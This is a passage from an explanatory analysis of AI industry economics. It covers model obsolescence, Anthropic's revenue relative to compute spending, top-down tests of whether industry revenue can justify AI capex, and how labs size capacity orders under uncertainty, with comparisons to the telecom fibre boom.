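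Newer models from rival developers took about four-fifths of the share that a model lost, or two-thirds under a narrower definition of the frontier. The developer's own successors took between a tenth and a third, and price competition accounted for almost none of it. The rate at which a model loses share can therefore be predicted roughly by multiplying how strongly customers respond to better models by how fast rivals' models improve.

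The price of a given quality of output fell by about 70% a year because new models offered more for the money. Developers rarely cut the prices of models already on sale, so an analyst who applies a 70% annual price fall to an existing model and also assumes it will have a short life would largely count the same loss twice.

In programming, models lost half their share in nine weeks. In role-play this took seven months, and in translation they didn't lose any share. Programming makes up half of the marketplace's classified traffic and is one of Anthropic's main markets.

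A payback estimate depends on revenue rather than revenue share. OpenRouter grew about twelvefold over a typical frontier version's first year, and the median version still on sale after that year earned only 8% less than it had at the start, or 39% less under the narrower definition. But OpenRouter's revenue grew faster than that of the largest labs. Zhang and colleagues estimate that at the labs' own growth rates, the fall would be 67–78%. Fast market growth can hide how quickly models become obsolete. When growth slows, the lost share becomes lost revenue, so slower growth and short model lives are worse together than either is alone.

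OpenRouter's customers are also unusually free to leave. Large companies with negotiated contracts and tested software probably switch more slowly, while a lab can move every user of its own chatbot to a new model on the day it launches. Anthropic's customers appear to have stayed even as its models changed. Its net revenue retention was about 900% in September 2026, meaning customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. AI coding tools grew very rapidly over that year, however, and the figure doesn't distinguish loyalty to Anthropic from customers buying more AI.

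### Whether the next model is growth or upkeep

Defenders of the per-model argument treat the next training run as optional, like a shop chain's decision to open more branches. In the three-model example, a lab that stops training collects $1,800 in year 4 and is well ahead. But if Zhang and colleagues are right, that lab would have little left to sell by year 5. Much of the money a lab spends on a new model replaces value the old one has lost, so the spending is closer to maintenance than expansion.

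The economists estimate that a version loses value at about 96% a year, so only a seventh to a quarter of spending on new versions adds to the total value of versions in use. The rest replaces obsolete ones. The skills and methods a developer carries from one model to the next last longer, losing an estimated 39–50% of their value a year. No developer discloses how it divides its spending between new versions and these skills and methods.

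These rates suggest how much the accounts understate a lab's profit by recording training costs immediately. At an 80% gross margin, about $5.7 billion of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2026 was spent on things other than serving customers. If all of it went into new versions, and a seventh to a quarter of that added lasting value, the operating result for the half would improve by $0.8–1.4 billion, turning a $693 million loss into a profit of $0.1–0.7 billion. The adjustment would be larger if much of the money went into longer-lasting skills. Spreading the cost over five years, as a cloud company might for a server, would add several billion dollars, but the evidence on how long models stay useful doesn't justify it.

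A lab could keep training models of the same size. The example lab would then make $900 in year 4, after spending $900 on a replacement for its third model. This works only if its rivals also stop growing their budgets, or if better methods let it keep up for the same money. Otherwise customers leave for the larger models, and the lab must either accept lower revenue or triple its costs again.

At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than it earned in the third quarter. Its 2 November filing reported $69.8 billion of compute and infrastructure payments due over the following 12 months. To earn $1.72 for each of those dollars, it would need about $120 billion of revenue. Sacra estimates that its run-rate revenue rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion at the end of October. If it kept growing at that pace, revenue over the 12 months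 would be about $116 billion, or $1.66 per dollar due, slightly short of $1.72. If its run-rate stayed at $80 billion, it would earn only about $1.15 per dollar due, which would leave very little to pay staff. The payments don't exactly match the compute expense that Anthropic will record, because some are for capacity it will use later and it may buy more at short notice.

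## Testing whether industry revenue can cover industry spending

The comparison of Anthropic's revenue with its compute bill also works for the whole industry. Analysts estimate the yearly revenue that would justify the industry's spending, then set it against what customers pay for AI:

Revenue needed = spending × revenue needed per dollar spent

Estimates published since 2023 of the revenue needed to cover the industry's spending range from $200 billion to $6 trillion, mostly because spending has grown. Analysts also disagree about the multiplier used to convert spending into required revenue, and some compare the result with today's revenue while others use a forecast for 2031.

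### Cahn's two doublings

The best-known version of this test is *AI's $200B Question* (Cahn, 2023), by a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia. It estimated the revenue needed by taking Nvidia's GPU sales, then about $50 billion a year, and doubling them twice. The first doubling, to $100 billion, covered the cost of running the chips in a data centre. The second, to $200 billion, gave the business that uses the computing a 50% margin.

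Nine months later, in *AI's $600B Question*, Cahn used the same method and got $600 billion, which implies Nvidia sales of about $150 billion a year. This time he described the first doubling as covering buildings and backup generators as well as energy. He did not state how long a chip lasts in either version. Both also leave out the cloud company's profit, so the true requirement was higher, as he acknowledged in 2023.

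Cahn used deliberately generous placeholders for revenue. In 2023 he assumed $10 billion a year each for Microsoft, Google, Meta and Apple, and $5 billion each for six other companies. OpenAI's $1 billion brought the total to about $70 billion, which left a gap of more than $125 billion. In 2024 the gap was $500 billion.

The 2023 spending has turned out fairly well for the owners of the chips. At one-year contract prices, the $40,000 H100 in the earlier example would earn about $99,000 over six years if rents hold, more than Cahn's first doubling required. The customers who rented those chips are much less certain to have earned their 50% margin, since many were labs spending investors' money.

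### Cahn's test with 2026 figures

Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $89 billion in the quarter it reported on 26 August 2026, according to Gayed (2026), in *The AI Payback Clock Is Running Backward*. Cahn's method then gives:

Yearly rate: $89 billion × 4 = $356 billion

With the rest of the data centre: $356 billion × 2 = $712 billion

With the buyer's margin: $712 billion × 2 ≈ $1.4 trillion

Cahn himself started from forecasts. Nvidia forecast total revenue of $108 billion for the following quarter. If data centres kept their 92% share of Nvidia's revenue, they would account for about $100 billion, and the industry would need $1.6 trillion in revenue.

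Cahn's own update in July was about twice as high. He expected AI infrastructure spending of $1.5 trillion in 2026 and put the revenue needed at about $3 trillion, according to 中财网's *AI需赚3万亿美元回本 科技巨头现金流压力大* (2026). He now starts from total spending, so he doubles only once. Chips that Nvidia doesn't make, such as Google's TPUs, explain part of the difference. But $1.5 trillion is well above other counts. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) projected that AI capex would approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, and doubling that puts the revenue needed at about $2 trillion.

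### Bain's ratio and JPMorgan's return

The consultancy Bain's *$2 trillion in new revenue needed to fund AI’s scaling trend* (2025) put capex at about $500 billion a year by 2030 and the revenue needed at $2 trillion. Bain multiplies capex by four because it assumes that cloud providers can sustainably spend about a quarter of their revenue on capex. The calculation does not explicitly include a return or an asset life.

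The owner of the $100 rack in the earlier example needs $36.40 of rent a year to cover running costs and earn a 10% return over five years. A lab that rents the rack and earns two dollars for each dollar it spends on compute would collect about $73 a year from its customers. Replacing the rack every five years costs $20 a year, or 27% of that revenue. Bain's 25% ratio is therefore reasonable for a mature industry in which the labs do about as well as Anthropic did in its best quarter.

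Cahn's single doubling gives $200 over the rack's life, or $40 a year. That covers the rent but leaves the lab only $3.60 a year for staff and everything else. His $3 trillion is therefore closer to what the hardware's owners need than to what the labs need to collect from customers.

Dina (2026), in *AI needs $6tn a year by 2031*, reports that in September 2026 Bain raised its estimate of required revenue to $6 trillion a year by 2031, based on capex of $1.5 trillion. Part of the increase is because the new figure includes upgrades to equipment already installed. The 2025 capex figure was also probably too low for the capacity it described. Bain then expected the world to need up to 200 gigawatts of additional AI computing by 2030, half of it in the United States. At $30–38 billion per gigawatt, that would cost $1.2–1.5 trillion a year over five years. Even the American half would cost $600–760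 billion a year.

Bain's forecast of where the $6 trillion would come from has a large hole in it:

| Source of revenue by 2031 | Yearly amount |
|---|---|
| Consumer AI, from subscriptions and advertising | $200–400 billion |
| AI sold to businesses | $1.0–1.4 trillion |
| Chatbots that carry advertising and replace much of web search | $100–200 billion or more |
| Self-driving vehicles and industrial automation | $400 billion |
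| Robots, simulations and digital copies of physical systems | $900 billion |
| **Total, using the top of each range** | **$3.3 trillion** |
| Left for products that don't exist yet | $2.7 trillion |

So 45% of the money has to come from products nobody sells today, such as drugs discovered by AI. Bain's article on the estimate, *New Innovation Is Required to Fund AI's $6 Trillion Buildout* (Quinn, 2026), argues that higher productivity alone can't justify the investment.

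*知名PE合伙人斯坦福授课* (赵) reports an estimate by Apoorv Agrawal, a partner at the investment firm Altimeter, that ChatGPT has roughly one billion users and earns about $10 a year from each, compared with about $70 for Meta and $100 for Alphabet. Matching Alphabet's revenue per user would add about $90 billion a year, close to the bottom of Bain's range for search advertising.

In November 2025, JPMorgan's analysts calculated that a 10% return on AI investment through 2030, which they estimated at more than $5 trillion, would require about $650 billion of revenue a year in perpetuity.

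| Test | Spending | Revenue needed | Return assumed | Asset life assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cahn, September 2023 | $50 billion of GPUs | $200 billion | 50% margin for the user of the computing, nothing for the cloud company | Not stated |
| Cahn, June 2024 | About $150 billion of GPUs | $600 billion | Same | Not stated |
| Bain, September 2025 | $500 billion a year by 2030 | $2 trillion a year | Implied by cloud providers' capex ratio | Not stated |
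| JPMorgan, November 2025 | Over $5 trillion through 2030 | $650 billion a year | 10% a year | Unlimited |
| Cahn, July 2026 | $1.5 trillion in 2026 | $3 trillion | 50% margin | Not stated |
| Bain, September 2026 | $1.5 trillion a year by 2031 | $6 trillion a year | Implied by cloud providers' capex ratio | Not stated |

Planned and forecast spending exceeds the 2025 assumptions. Four companies plan more than $720 billion of capex in 2026, though not all of it is for AI, while Bain expected the whole industry to need $500 billion in 2030. TrendForce's forecasts for nine companies total about $2.5 trillion for 2026 and 2027. That is half of JPMorgan's five-year total of $5 trillion, in the first two years of the period.

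### Why passing depreciation is a low bar

The investor Bob Elliott wrote in *The Shit Returns Coming on All This AI Capex* (2026) that AI revenue had overtaken depreciation by June 2026, and called this "a very low bar". Exceeding depreciation is a far easier test than Cahn's because depreciation is only one of the costs revenue has to cover.

The company that bought one rack in its first year, two in its second and four in its third has depreciation of 7 × $20 = $140 in the third year. Revenue of $140 would meet Elliott's bar, but running the racks costs $70, and the company would need $255 of rent to earn a 10% return on them. It also spent $400 on new racks that year. Depreciation also excludes the cost of the labs' research staff.

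Elliott argues that AI revenue has recently grown by about 100% a year and would have to grow even faster over the next five years to earn a decent return on planned capex. Doubling every year for five years multiplies revenue by 32, so an industry with revenue of about $190 billion in 2026 would reach Bain's target of $6 trillion in 2031 without faster growth. Elliott's conclusion therefore holds only if 2026 revenue is lower than $190 billion or the target is higher than $6 trillion.

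Gayed compares growth rates instead. He would change his pessimistic view if AI revenue grew at least as fast as capex for four quarters in a row, and he thinks the second quarter of 2026 failed this test. Purchases of property and equipment by Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta rose 87% from a year earlier, but the quarter would have passed on Elliott's growth rate for AI revenue. Capex at five large spenders rose from 17% of their total revenue in a 2024 quarter to 37% two years later, which is a less ambiguous sign of strain. That share is already above the 25% that Bain considers sustainable, even though total revenue includes Amazon's retail sales.

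### What counts as AI revenue

Estimates of AI revenue in 2025 differ by a factor of 40, and *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue 2025* explains that they measure different things. The lowest is $37 billion. Adding up the run-rates that AI vendors disclose gives $100–135 billion. Among research firms, IDC counted $307 billion of spending on "AI solutions", and Gartner forecast $1.478 trillion for all AI spending.

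Gartner's total includes servers and other hardware, so using it in a top-down test would count the industry's spending as the revenue meant to cover it. The $337 billion in S&P Global's *AI infrastructure results in 2025 top expectations, forecast upgraded* (2026) has the same problem, because it is what suppliers of AI hardware and related equipment received from their customers. Agrawal estimates that AI added about $300 billion of revenue over two years but that about 75% of it went to chip makers, which leaves about $75 billion for everyone else.

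The vendors' $100–135 billion is the most suitable of these totals, though it may still count some dollars twice. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Anthropic records the full price customers pay for its models on a partner's cloud, then treats the partner's share as an expense. Before 2026, OpenAI recorded only the 20% that Microsoft passed on to it.

Suppose a customer pays $100 to use an Anthropic model through a cloud company, and the computing costs $40. Epoch AI cites a report that Anthropic gives its partners about half of the gross margin, which would be $30 here. Anthropic records $100 of revenue, and the cloud company may record $70 for the computing and its share of the margin. Their combined revenue would be $170, although the customer paid $100. For a $100 sale of an OpenAI model through Microsoft, the combined revenue would have been $120 under the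 companies' old arrangement. That overlap ended when Microsoft stopped sharing the revenue.

The labs' cloud rent is a much larger source of double counting. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly spent $16.3 billion and $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, while their combined revenue was about $17.7 billion. At least $5.4 billion of this $23.1 billion in spending must therefore have come from investors or savings. Counting cloud companies' AI revenue instead of the labs' revenue avoids the double counting but includes this money, which did not come from the labs' customers.

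A sound total of industry revenue would add the labs' sales to cloud companies' AI sales to other customers. Cloud companies don't publish those sales, but the labs' revenue is easier to estimate. Anthropic's annual revenue run-rate was about $80 billion in October 2026, and OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $40 billion a year. Together that is about $120 billion a year, as much as all the vendors disclosed for 2025.

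### Computing that reports no AI revenue

Companies other than the leading labs use most AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million "H100 equivalents" were in operation at the end of 2025, counting each chip as the number of H100s that would match its peak speed.

| User | Millions of H100 equivalents | Likely range | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 | 1.2–2.2 | 11% |
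| Google DeepMind | 1.6 | 1.0–2.6 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.2 | 0.8–1.7 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 | 0.6–1.6 | 6% |
| xAI, now SpaceXAI | 0.6–0.7 | Not given | 4% |
| Everyone else | about 10 | | 62% |

The total is based on the assumption that chips start running three months after they are sold. If they take six months, only about 12 million were running and the five labs' share was closer to half.

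The remaining chips serve smaller AI developers, companies that run freely available models, and uses such as image generation and biology. A large part of them run the systems that choose which advertisements and posts people see. Google says about half of its AI computing goes to its cloud business, which includes selling its own Gemini models to companies. Epoch AI thinks DeepMind uses between a third and two-thirds of Google's total. At Meta, recommendation systems probably use about half of the company's AI computing.

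Meta's recommendation systems earn money that it reports as advertising revenue, so leaving that money out makes the industry's shortfall look too large. Counting all of Meta's advertising revenue, more than $200 billion a year, would make the shortfall look too small, because Meta sold advertisements long before it bought AI chips. The right figure is the extra revenue the chips produce, which Meta doesn't disclose. If half of its roughly $140 billion of capex in 2026 served advertising, the chips would need to add about $70 billion a year, about a third of Meta's advertising revenue, to pay for continued spending at that rate.

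### Spending on capacity for later years

Defenders of the spending object that the tests compare today's revenue with capacity that will earn money for years. This is a good objection to Cahn's version, which compared a single year's revenue with the $200 billion that one year's chips had to earn over their whole lives. That comparison is valid only if spending is constant. For example, a company that buys $100 of racks every year, with each batch earning $200 over five years, has five batches in use and takes in $200 a year.

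If spending grows, older batches are smaller, so the revenue needed today is lower. Epoch AI puts the growth of the largest cloud companies' capex at about 70% a year. At that rate, with a five-year life and even earnings, the fleet needs to bring in this share of Cahn's figure:

(1 + 1/1.7 + 1/1.7² + 1/1.7³ + 1/1.7⁴) ÷ 5 ≈ 45%

Applying this to the $1.6 trillion calculated above gives about $720 billion a year for the whole industry. OpenAI and Anthropic had about 18% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, so their share of the $720 billion is about $130 billion. If their compute quadrupled in 2026 while the world's tripled, as Epoch AI thought likely in May, their share would rise to 24% and the revenue needed to about $175 billion. Their revenue is about $120 billion a year, so the two labs fall short by between a tenth and a third, a far smaller gap than the one between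 $120 billion and $1.6 trillion. This calculation still leaves out any profit for the cloud companies.

The lower requirement is temporary. If spending stopped growing now, batches of today's size would replace all the older ones within five years, and the industry would then need the full $1.6 trillion. Revenue would have to more than double just to support flat spending.

Waiting for demand is also more expensive with chips than with most infrastructure. When readers of Cahn's first article compared GPUs to railways, whose traffic eventually arrived, he replied that a railway can charge a premium for a route nobody else serves, whereas GPU-hours are becoming a commodity. Unlike railway track, chips also lose value when better ones are invented. In a $38 billion data centre, this argument applies to the $24 billion of computing equipment and much less to the $14 billion of buildings and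 power.

Partners at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) deny that companies are building ahead of demand. 董 reports in *顶尖风投a16z：顶尖人才涌向AI基建，基础设施设计将“推倒重来”* that Martin Casado contrasted AI with the unused fibre-optic cable of the late 1990s, saying that customers now buy almost every GPU before it is made. Casado was launching a fund that invests in AI infrastructure, and he spoke in August, before the reports of unsold servers in November. Advance orders are good evidence that a chip will be rented, but weaker evidence that the renter has paying customers, which the top-down tests are meant to measure.

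### Replacing worn-out capacity

Other critics think the tests are too lenient because they leave out the cost of replacing chips. This cost is easy to overlook today because it is a small share of spending. If spending grows 70% a year and chips last five years, the chips due for replacement this year cost only about 7% of the industry's current spending (1 ÷ 1.7⁵). Nearly all the rest adds capacity. In an industry that had stopped growing, all of the spending would go to replacement.

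The omission matters most for JPMorgan's test, because no chip earns revenue forever. A 10% return on $5 trillion is $500 billion a year, which leaves $150 billion of the test's $650 billion in annual revenue for running costs and new chips. If two-thirds of the $5 trillion bought computing equipment with a six-year life, recovering that part with a 10% return would take about $765 billion a year. Buildings would need another $170 billion, and running about 130 gigawatts of sites would cost roughly $120 billion, bringing the total to a little over $1 trillion. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, attributes a $1 trillion figure to JPMorgan for the same 10% return, but press reports from November 2025 gave $650 billion.

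Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. At that rate, replacing the same computing power after five years would cost roughly a quarter as much. The owner benefits only if customers keep paying the old price for that computing power, but rivals with newer chips can charge less. More efficient models can also reduce revenue. According to 中财网, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in July that its newest model was 54% more token-efficient on programming tasks. If the price per token stayed the same, customers would have to do 54% more work with the model for OpenAI to earn as much as before.

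## Deciding how much capacity to order before demand is known

Companies will rely on revenue from 2028 to pay for capacity they are ordering now. If they order too little, they turn customers away or rent extra chips at short notice for a higher price. If they order too much, they pay for chips that nobody uses. They can't wait for demand to become clear, because several parts of a data centre take years to arrive.

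### How early the orders go in

| What a site needs | Time it takes |
|---|---|
| Building, from the start of construction to operation | Just over 1 year to about 3.6 years |
| Solar panels and batteries on the site | About 2 years |
| Gas power plant on the site | About 4 years, or 3 if the turbines come early |
| Grid connection | 2.5 to 5 years depending on the state, and over 5 in some regions |
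| New gas turbine | 4 to 7 years on current waiting lists |
| Transformers and high-voltage circuit breakers | Often several years |

The building times are Epoch AI's, as reported by the property news site GlobeSt (2026). Epoch AI counts from when satellite images or permits show that work has begun, so its figures exclude the time a company spends finding land and applying for power. It normally allows 150 days between a finished roof and first operation for fitting out the building and installing racks. Chips can take even longer to obtain than buildings take to construct. For example, the additional TPU capacity Anthropic expects to buy will arrive between 2028 and 2031.

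A data centre cannot open until its slowest part is ready, which is often the power supply. At OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, the builders plan to run the site on gas turbines first and connect to the grid later, according to Epoch AI.

The power figures in the table come from Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026), in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, a November study that also puts a price on the wait. They modelled a site with 100,000 GPUs at locations across the continental United States and charged each source of power $2.40, an H100 rental price, for every GPU-hour lost before it was ready:

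100,000 GPUs × 8,760 hours × $2.40 ≈ $2.1 billion a year

A grid connection that takes five years therefore costs about $6.3 billion more in lost computing than a solar plant that takes two. Grid power is usually cheapest if the delay costs nothing. When the cost of delay is included, solar panels and batteries that supply the site with direct current are cheapest in 85% of locations, or about 55% if gas plants take three years instead of four.

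The study doesn't count chips that are actually sitting idle, and charging the full rent of $2.40 per GPU-hour is right only for an owner that has already bought its chips. An owner that can postpone the purchase loses only the profit, which is about $0.70 after the $1.70 per GPU-hour that an H100 costs to provide. In the typical location, grid and solar power are equally good when a GPU-hour is worth $1.61, so at $0.70 the grid would be the better choice in most places. Speed is worth far more to a company whose chips have arrived, or during a shortage that pushes rents well above cost.

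### The newsvendor rule

The standard model for ordering under uncertainty is the newsvendor problem, named after a seller who buys newspapers each morning and can't return the unsold ones. Each extra copy earns a profit if a customer wants it and loses its cost otherwise. The seller should keep adding copies until the expected gain from one more equals the expected loss:

Probability that demand doesn't exceed the order = profit lost per unit short ÷ (profit lost per unit short + loss per unit unsold)

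Anthropic earned $2.08 of revenue for each dollar of compute in the second quarter of 2026. On that basis, it loses $1.08 of profit for each dollar of capacity it is short and $1 for each dollar it doesn't use. The rule gives 1.08 ÷ 2.08, or 52%, so Anthropic should order enough capacity to meet the 52nd percentile of its demand forecast. An extra dollar of capacity is therefore worth ordering if it has at least a 48% chance of being sold.

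The table applies the rule to a lab whose median forecast is demand for $100 billion of compute a year. The lab sees a 10% chance of demand below $50 billion and a 10% chance of demand above $200 billion, and its forecast follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

| Assumption | Loss per dollar short | Loss per dollar unused | Percentile to order for | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute earns $2.08 per dollar | $1.08 | $1.00 | 52nd | $103 billion |
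| Compute earns $1.35 | $0.35 | $1.00 | 26th | $71 billion |
| Compute earns $2.08, and the lab resells unused capacity at half price | $1.08 | $0.50 | 68th | $129 billion |
| Compute earns $2.08, and the lab can rent more at short notice for 50% extra | $0.50 | $1.00 | 33rd | $79 billion |

Every row uses the same demand forecast, but the largest order is 80% bigger than the smallest. A lab that earns $1.35 per dollar spent on capacity should order less than it expects to need and accept running short in about three years out of four. A lab that can sublet should order more, although falling rents, like those in November 2026, reduce what it can recover. The last row resembles Anthropic's position in the third quarter, when it bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments. Short-term compute is least reliable when a lab needs it most, because its rivals are likely to be short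 of chips too.

### Which dollar of compute to count

The $2.08 is an average over all of Anthropic's compute, but the rule uses the return on the last dollar ordered. Two other figures from Anthropic's accounts give very different order sizes. Between the second and third quarters, its revenue rose by about $1.25 for each extra dollar of compute, which would put the order at the 20th percentile, or $63 billion in the example. At an 80% gross margin, each dollar of compute used to serve customers brings in $5, which would put the order at the 80th percentile, or $158 billion.

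The $5 figure is right only if a lab that runs short of capacity has to turn customers away. The lab can first move chips from research to customers, in which case it loses research instead. It can also use spare capacity for research. The size of the order therefore depends heavily on what an additional dollar of research is worth, which no lab publishes and which may take years to become clear.

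Anthropic's average may also have been high because the company had ordered too little compute. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that it had planned for tenfold growth, but that revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of 80-fold in the first quarter (Fortune, 2026). A company with more customers than it planned for earns more revenue per dollar of compute. If Anthropic then based its orders on the $2.08 average, it would be assuming that revenue per dollar stays as high as it was during a shortage.

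A shortage can also drive away customers who would have paid for years. If each dollar of missing capacity cost another $0.50 in later profit, the order at $2.08 would rise from the 52nd percentile to the 61st, or $117 billion. *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software developers from The Pragmatic Engineer, described restrictions on Anthropic's coding tool in the spring and asked whether a lack of capacity was the reason. Anthropic relaxed some limits when it rented chips from SpaceX. Its revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, so the shortage evidently didn't drive away many customers, though revenue might have grown faster without it.

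The rule also maximises average profit without accounting for whether the company would survive a bad year. At $2.08 of revenue per dollar of compute, demand for $50 billion of compute would bring in $104 billion. That would just cover the $103 billion order, before staff costs, but would fall $54 billion short of the $158 billion order.

### Amodei's account of the choice

Amodei described this problem in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in early 2026. Anthropic had about $10 billion of annualised revenue and had grown tenfold each year. Another two years at that rate would bring revenue to $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Data centres take a year or two to build or reserve. If he bought $1 trillion a year of compute and revenue came to only $800 billion, he said, no hedge could prevent bankruptcy. The same would happen if growth arrived a year late or was fivefold a year instead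 of tenfold.

He therefore ordered enough for "pretty strong upside worlds" but not for continued tenfold growth. He argued that business customers are less fickle than consumers and that high margins give Anthropic room for error. He also suspected that some rivals hadn't worked out the risks they were taking.

Patel objected that this caution was hard to reconcile with Amodei's view that AI matching a "country of geniuses" was probably one to three years away. A lab that believed this, Patel argued, should want as much compute as it could get, especially if a competitor was buying more. Amodei replied that he was confident about the technology but much less confident about how quickly customers would pay for it, and he thought revenue could lag the technology by one or two years, or even five. Patel's point about competitors is harder to answer, because a lab that orders cautiously could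 lose its customers to a bolder rival before that rival runs out of money.

Amodei also gave a simple model of why a lab's profit depends on its forecasting error. A lab pays $100 billion a year for compute, uses half to serve customers who pay $150 billion and half for research, and makes a profit of $50 billion. The other two rows below extend his example to demand a third lower and a third higher.

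| Demand | Revenue | Compute serving customers | Compute left for research | Revenue minus compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As forecast | $150 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| A third lower | $100 billion | $33 billion | $67 billion | 0 |
| A third higher | $200 billion | $67 billion | $33 billion | $100 billion |

A lab that underestimates demand reports a large profit but has little compute left for research, while a lab that overestimates demand makes no money but trains a larger model. Amodei added that each extra dollar of research brings a smaller gain, because a model's abilities rise with the logarithm of the compute spent on it. Profit is therefore an unreliable sign that a lab ordered the right amount of capacity, and a loss in one year doesn't show that its models can't be profitable.

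Anthropic's run-rate revenue was about $81 billion by the end of October, after growing by about $10 billion in a month, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026). Two more such months would bring it to about $100 billion, the figure implied by tenfold growth for the end of 2026. If the company had instead ordered capacity for 80-fold growth from its roughly $9 billion at the end of 2025, it would have prepared for about $720 billion in run-rate revenue.

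### Ordering in stages

A company can reduce the risk by ordering the slow parts early and the expensive parts late. In Epoch AI's model of a one-gigawatt site, the building and power connection account for about 21% of the yearly cost and the computing equipment for most of the rest. If a lab orders only the building and power now, and buys chips once demand is clear, an unneeded dollar of planned capacity costs it $0.21 instead of $1. The newsvendor rule then gives:

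1.08 ÷ (1.08 + 0.21) ≈ 84%

In the earlier example, the lab would secure buildings and power for about $170 billion of yearly compute and install chips only in the part it needs. Empty buildings would then be weaker evidence of a mistake than idle chips. Chips also have waiting lists, which reduces the benefit of this approach in practice.

Naver, South Korea's largest internet company, is building a 200-megawatt AI data centre and has signed one customer, for about 20 megawatts. Second Order by TKN's *Hyperscalers Stack* (2026) reports that the funding is designed to follow new tenants. Epoch AI cites OpenAI's decision to drop a planned expansion at Abilene as evidence that plans can change after construction begins.

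Cancellable contracts, such as Anthropic's with SpaceX, also make a large order safer. A lab might pay $1.50 for a unit of capacity that would cost $1 under a long contract, in return for being able to leave after three months. Each unused unit would then cost the lab about $0.38, and each unit it was short would cost it $0.58 in lost profit. With those costs, the rule gives the 61st percentile of demand, compared with the 52nd for fixed capacity at the normal price. However, SpaceX can also cancel, so Anthropic could lose the chips during a shortage.

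AWS has said its capacity is sold out into 2028, according to Second Order by TKN. Customers have therefore signed for capacity that Amazon has yet to deliver, so Amazon is not building purely on its own forecast. Selling out is strong evidence of orders but weaker evidence of how much computing people will use. OpenAI and Anthropic probably account for about 43% of AWS's backlog, so much of the sold-out capacity depends on two labs' forecasts. Kahn points out that Anthropic's own customers can leave at any time, while its compute payments are fixed.

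### Forecasts that were too low, and one that may be too high

Most forecasters have underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that the general public and superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting world events, were the furthest below the actual result. AI experts were closer but still too low, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September.

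Some revenue forecasts were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two labs passed $100 billion in July. The scenario *AI 2027* put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic had about $65 billion.

Model capability and revenue don't always move together. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the AI 2027 scenario's pace, later revised to about 75%, yet revenue was 71% above the scenario's figure. A buyer of compute therefore needs a forecast of what customers will pay, separate from any forecast of what models will be able to do.

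Of Todd's forecasts, only the one for revenue may prove too high. His middle estimate was that the frontier labs would reach $225 billion a year by the end of 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI together had about $131 billion a year at the end of October, so they and any other labs he counted would have to add more than $90 billion in two months.

OpenAI missed a much more recent target. According to Huxiu, press reports in October said OpenAI expected run-rate revenue of at least $70 billion by the end of the year. At the end of November it was still about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below OpenAI's internal forecast for the quarter. A lab that ordered compute for $70 billion of revenue and received $50 billion would earn 29% less per dollar of compute than planned. The same shortfall would reduce Anthropic's third-quarter figure from $1.72 to $1.23.

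OpenAI still forecasts $105 billion of revenue for 2027. If its run-rate grows at a steady rate from $50 billion, it would have to reach about $190 billion by the end of that year to meet the forecast. Advertising won't close much of the gap soon. The advertising run-rate rose from $2 billion to $3 billion in under a month, but the higher figure is annualised from a single day's revenue, on Cyber Monday.

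Todd's evidence and OpenAI's missed target support different conclusions partly because the first concerns total demand and the second concerns one lab's share of it. Anthropic gained about $10 billion of run-rate revenue in October while OpenAI stayed level, so their combined run-rate revenue still grew by 8%. Total demand is easier to forecast than one lab's share. A cloud company that can move its chips between labs therefore takes less risk than the lab that signs the contract, provided another lab wants the chips at a similar price.

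### The telecom precedent

Telecom companies made a much larger forecasting error in the late 1990s. They justified new fibre-optic networks with the claim that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days. *The Capex Cycle* (2026), a research note that compares the two booms, traces the claim to one carrier's marketing, which industry and government reports then repeated. The researcher Andrew Odlyzko found that traffic was roughly doubling each year.

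Over two years, traffic that doubles every hundred days grows about 160-fold, while traffic that doubles yearly grows fourfold. A network sized for two years of growth at the false hundred-day rate would have had about 40 times too much capacity, and traffic would have needed more than five further years to fill it. Companies laid more than 80 million miles of fibre in the United States, and industry estimates suggest that most of it carried no traffic for years. Long-distance capacity prices fell by around 90%, and carriers that had borrowed to build couldn't repay their debts. WorldCom, which had also falsified its accounts, filed for bankruptcy in 2002 with $41 billion of debt.

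Amodei's tenfold yearly growth is nearly as fast, since it means doubling about every 110 days. The main difference is that Anthropic's growth appears in its own accounts, while nobody had measured the traffic in the telecom claim. The comparison is still a reason not to assume that such growth will last for the two or more years it takes to build a data centre.

Two other differences affect how much an error would cost. The carriers relied heavily on debt, whereas *The Capex Cycle* noted in June 2026 that the largest technology companies paid for most of their AI spending from operating cash flow. That advantage has shrunk, because four of those companies spent more in the third quarter than their operations brought in. An AI surplus would also be worse than a surplus of unlit fibre, which stayed useful for decades and was eventually used. If AI demand took five years to catch up, today's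 chips would be close to replacement before anyone needed them.

Suppliers also financed some of the demand in both cases. Makers of telecom equipment had committed perhaps $25–33 billion in loans to their customers by late 2000, and today's chip makers and cloud companies invest in the labs that buy from them. A forecaster who extrapolates from the labs' purchases may therefore be projecting spending that the suppliers financed.

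### What could reduce demand

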